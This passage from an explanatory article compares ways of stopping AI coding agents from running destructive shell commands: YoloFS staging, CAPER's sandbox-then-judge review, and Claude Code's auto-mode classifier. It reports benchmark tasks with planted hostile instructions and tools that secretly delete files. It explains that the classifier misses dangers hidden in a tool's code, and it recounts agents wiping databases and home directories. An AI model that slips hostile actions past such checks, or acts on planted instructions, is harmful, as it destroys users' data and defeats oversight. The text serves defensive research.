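| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 | about 200 |

YoloFS therefore required about 0.5 fewer prompts per task than Claude Code, and almost all of the reduction came from work inside the project. Codex's sandbox did equally well without staging anything. Claude Code now normally starts in auto mode, so YoloFS would save most of its users fewer prompts today.

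The counts also exclude the final review. If every task ended with its own review, YoloFS would need up to 1.4 decisions per task, more than Claude Code's 0.9. In a longer session, one review covers many tasks. YoloFS saves half a prompt per task, so the prompts saved over two tasks offset that review.

### CAPER runs the command before deciding

YoloFS relies on the agent to notice its own mistakes and on the user to catch the rest. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes CAPER, a system that instead runs each shell command in a sandbox and has a separate model judge the command by its consequences.

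In one test, a user asks an agent to run a database migration with `make migrate`. The command performs the migration but also deletes three tables.

1. CAPER takes a snapshot of the container, an isolated environment that holds the project and has no network access.
2. It runs `make migrate` there and records what the command does to files and which connections it attempts. The agent doesn't get the output yet.
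3. It condenses the record into a short report of lasting file changes, connection attempts, output and any reading of passwords or keys. In this case, the report shows the database file shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB.
4. The reviewing model receives the user's request, the conversation so far, the command and the report. It blocks the command because the database has apparently lost data and there is no backup.
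5. CAPER restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason. The agent backs up the database and runs only the migration script, and the tables survive.

If the model had allowed the command, CAPER would have kept the result without running it again. The model inferred the loss from the file's size, so it might also block a migration meant to shrink a database.

Running the command mainly helped avoid false alarms. Wu, Chen and colleagues also tried a version in which a model predicted the effects from the command and the files it referred to. With this version, 3.9% of dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 7.8% when CAPER ran the command. But it blocked 61.8% of harmless commands in the same test, while CAPER blocked 1.0%.

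### Dangerous commands and their harmless twins

Wu, Chen and colleagues tested CAPER on two sets of tasks. The broader one comes from Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SABER*, who put agents in realistic project folders and judge them by the commands they run and the state they leave behind. The tasks cover three situations:

- Someone has planted hostile instructions in the project's files.
- The request is reasonable, but one way of doing it is reckless, such as resetting a whole database to make a small change.
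- The request sounds fine, but something in the project, such as a README file, shows that carrying it out would be unsafe.

The other set, YoloFS-Ext, extends Zhong and colleagues' hidden-damage tests to 102 dangerous tasks. In each, the user asks the agent to run a particular tool, which does the job but also deletes or overwrites a file the user never mentioned. Every dangerous task has a harmless version with the same request, command and project files, but its tool does only the job. In one pair, both tools copy a project to a staging folder, but the dangerous one also replaces the original source code with a comment.

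The twins expose approvers that are merely strict. An approver that has only the request and the command receives the same input for both tasks in a pair, so:

*chance of blocking the dangerous command = chance of blocking its twin*

Such an approver can block more dangerous commands only by blocking more harmless ones too.

| System | Dangerous commands blocked | Harmless twins blocked | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | SABER tasks that ended in harm |
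|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | | | 71.6% | 19.7% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 3.9% | 3.9% | 62.7% | 14.8% |
| YoloFS | | | 35.3% | 21.2% |
| CAPER inside Claude Code | 62.7% | 2.0% | 6.9% | 10.0% |
| CAPER | 84.3% | 1.0% | 7.8% | 6.7% |

Auto mode blocked four of the 102 dangerous commands and four of the twins, while CAPER blocked 86 of the dangerous commands and one twin. Agents sometimes avoided the dangerous command without being stopped, so harm was less common than the blocking rates would suggest.

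Wu, Chen and colleagues scored the staged files as they would reach the user, so "harm" on YoloFS-Ext means damage that was still waiting for review. Their version of YoloFS also blocked nothing and did not ask about private keys, which puts it at a disadvantage on SABER's tasks about leaks. The test still supports CAPER's use of a separate reviewer. Of the 102 dangerous tasks, 33 of the 36 in which the agent undid nothing ended in harm, compared with only three of the 66 in which it undid something.

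### Why auto mode caught so few

Auto mode blocked 89% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, where the danger was visible in the command's text. In YoloFS-Ext, the command's text is harmless and the danger is in the tool's code, which auto mode's classifier doesn't receive because the tool was already in the project. Anthropic says the classifier does evaluate code that the agent wrote earlier in the session, but the agent hadn't written any in YoloFS-Ext.

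The user had also asked for the exact command. Auto mode treats a specific request as consent, which is sensible in ordinary work but counts against it in this test.

The researchers also replaced the models, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna as auto mode's classifier and GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent, so the 3.9% score does not measure the product Anthropic ships. The comparison with CAPER is fairer as a result, since both used the same reviewing model. The substitution is unlikely to explain much of the low score, because a better classifier would still lack the tool's code.

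Auto mode's miss rate has varied this much before. Ji and colleagues measured 81% on their deliberately vague requests, while Anthropic reported 17%. None of these figures is auto mode's general miss rate, because that depends on how often each kind of danger comes up.

Wu, Chen and colleagues built both CAPER, the winning system, and YoloFS-Ext, the test on which it won by the widest margin. On SABER, they changed the scoring rules after finding false positives, but CAPER also came first under the original rules, with 9.0% of tasks ending in harm, compared with 16.0% for auto mode. They ran each task only once per system.

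CAPER's lead on SABER also came mostly from harms other than lost data, such as leaked information and tampering with code. Of the tasks about destroying databases and other stored data, 14.3% ended in harm with CAPER and 13.0% with auto mode. For destroyed files, the figures were 10.6% and 14.9%. These categories contain too few tasks to show which system is better at preventing data loss. More of the destructive commands in SABER may name what they destroy, in which case reading the text is often enough.

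CAPER also takes time. The median review lasted 3.2 seconds, and the sandbox added about half a second to each allowed command. A turn with 300 shell commands would take roughly 18 minutes longer than with no review.

### What undoing cannot reach

Staging and snapshots work only on what the computer controls. In Zhong and colleagues' collection, 39% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks with a known type involved deletion and 44% involved unwanted writes, both of which a filesystem can undo. The other 17% were leaked secrets, which a filesystem can't make secret again.

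Remote systems are a bigger problem for these designs in the incidents from earlier sections. Versions of YoloFS or CAPER for macOS and Windows could have protected the home directories lost to a stray tilde or a misread `$HOME`. They couldn't have restored Grigorev's database, which was on Amazon's servers. If CAPER's container had the network off, `terraform destroy` would have failed to connect, and the report would have shown the attempt but not the database it would have deleted. With the network on, the deletion could have finished before the reviewing model made its decision.

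*Parallax* (2026), a proposed security design for agents, saves local files before a destructive action and requires a person's approval for irreversible outside actions, such as sending an email. This would limit approval prompts to cases where a mistake is permanent.

A product would have to identify those actions. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts 536 agent tools into five classes by how fully their effects can be reversed. It puts 115 in the irreversible class, more than half of the 203 tools that do anything besides read. These labels are drafts, and when Sufi reviewed a sample with an AI's help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched them. Most of the other ratings moved the tool to a class whose effects are harder to undo.

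Their definition of an exact undo has three requirements. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state, the agent or its user must have the authority to restore it, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. Deleting a public message fails the last requirement if anyone has read it.

Undoing can also destroy work. Waghmare and Sufi simulated a colleague adding to a file after an agent had edited it. Restoring the version from before the agent's edit also erased the colleague's addition. Merging the two versions kept the addition when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but left the conflict unresolved when they overlapped. A long agent session makes this more likely because other people have more time to change the same files.

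### The final review

Unlike a permission prompt, a review at the end of a task shows the user effects instead of commands. The agent also isn't left waiting in the middle of the task, and nothing is lost while the user thinks. Anthropic says that research agents at Nuro already work this way, running overnight and leaving finished pull requests for people to review in the morning.

But people may also approve the final changes without reading them. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, described earlier, 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with agents' code, and 55% had trouble reviewing large changes or changes to many files. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests from agents in popular projects, though unreviewed changes were much rarer in Agarwal and colleagues' later data.

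A single review also puts every change in one list. In one of their speed tests, Zhong and colleagues built the Linux kernel, and the session ended with more than 100,000 files to commit. Nobody would read a list that long, and a deleted source file could easily go unnoticed among the compiled ones. Showing deletions first, along with changes outside the project, would help because a build produces few of either.

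Once the user commits, YoloFS deletes the files from the real disk. Keeping the originals for a few weeks afterward, as Gmail does with deleted mail, would use more storage but give users who didn't read the review time to notice what was missing.
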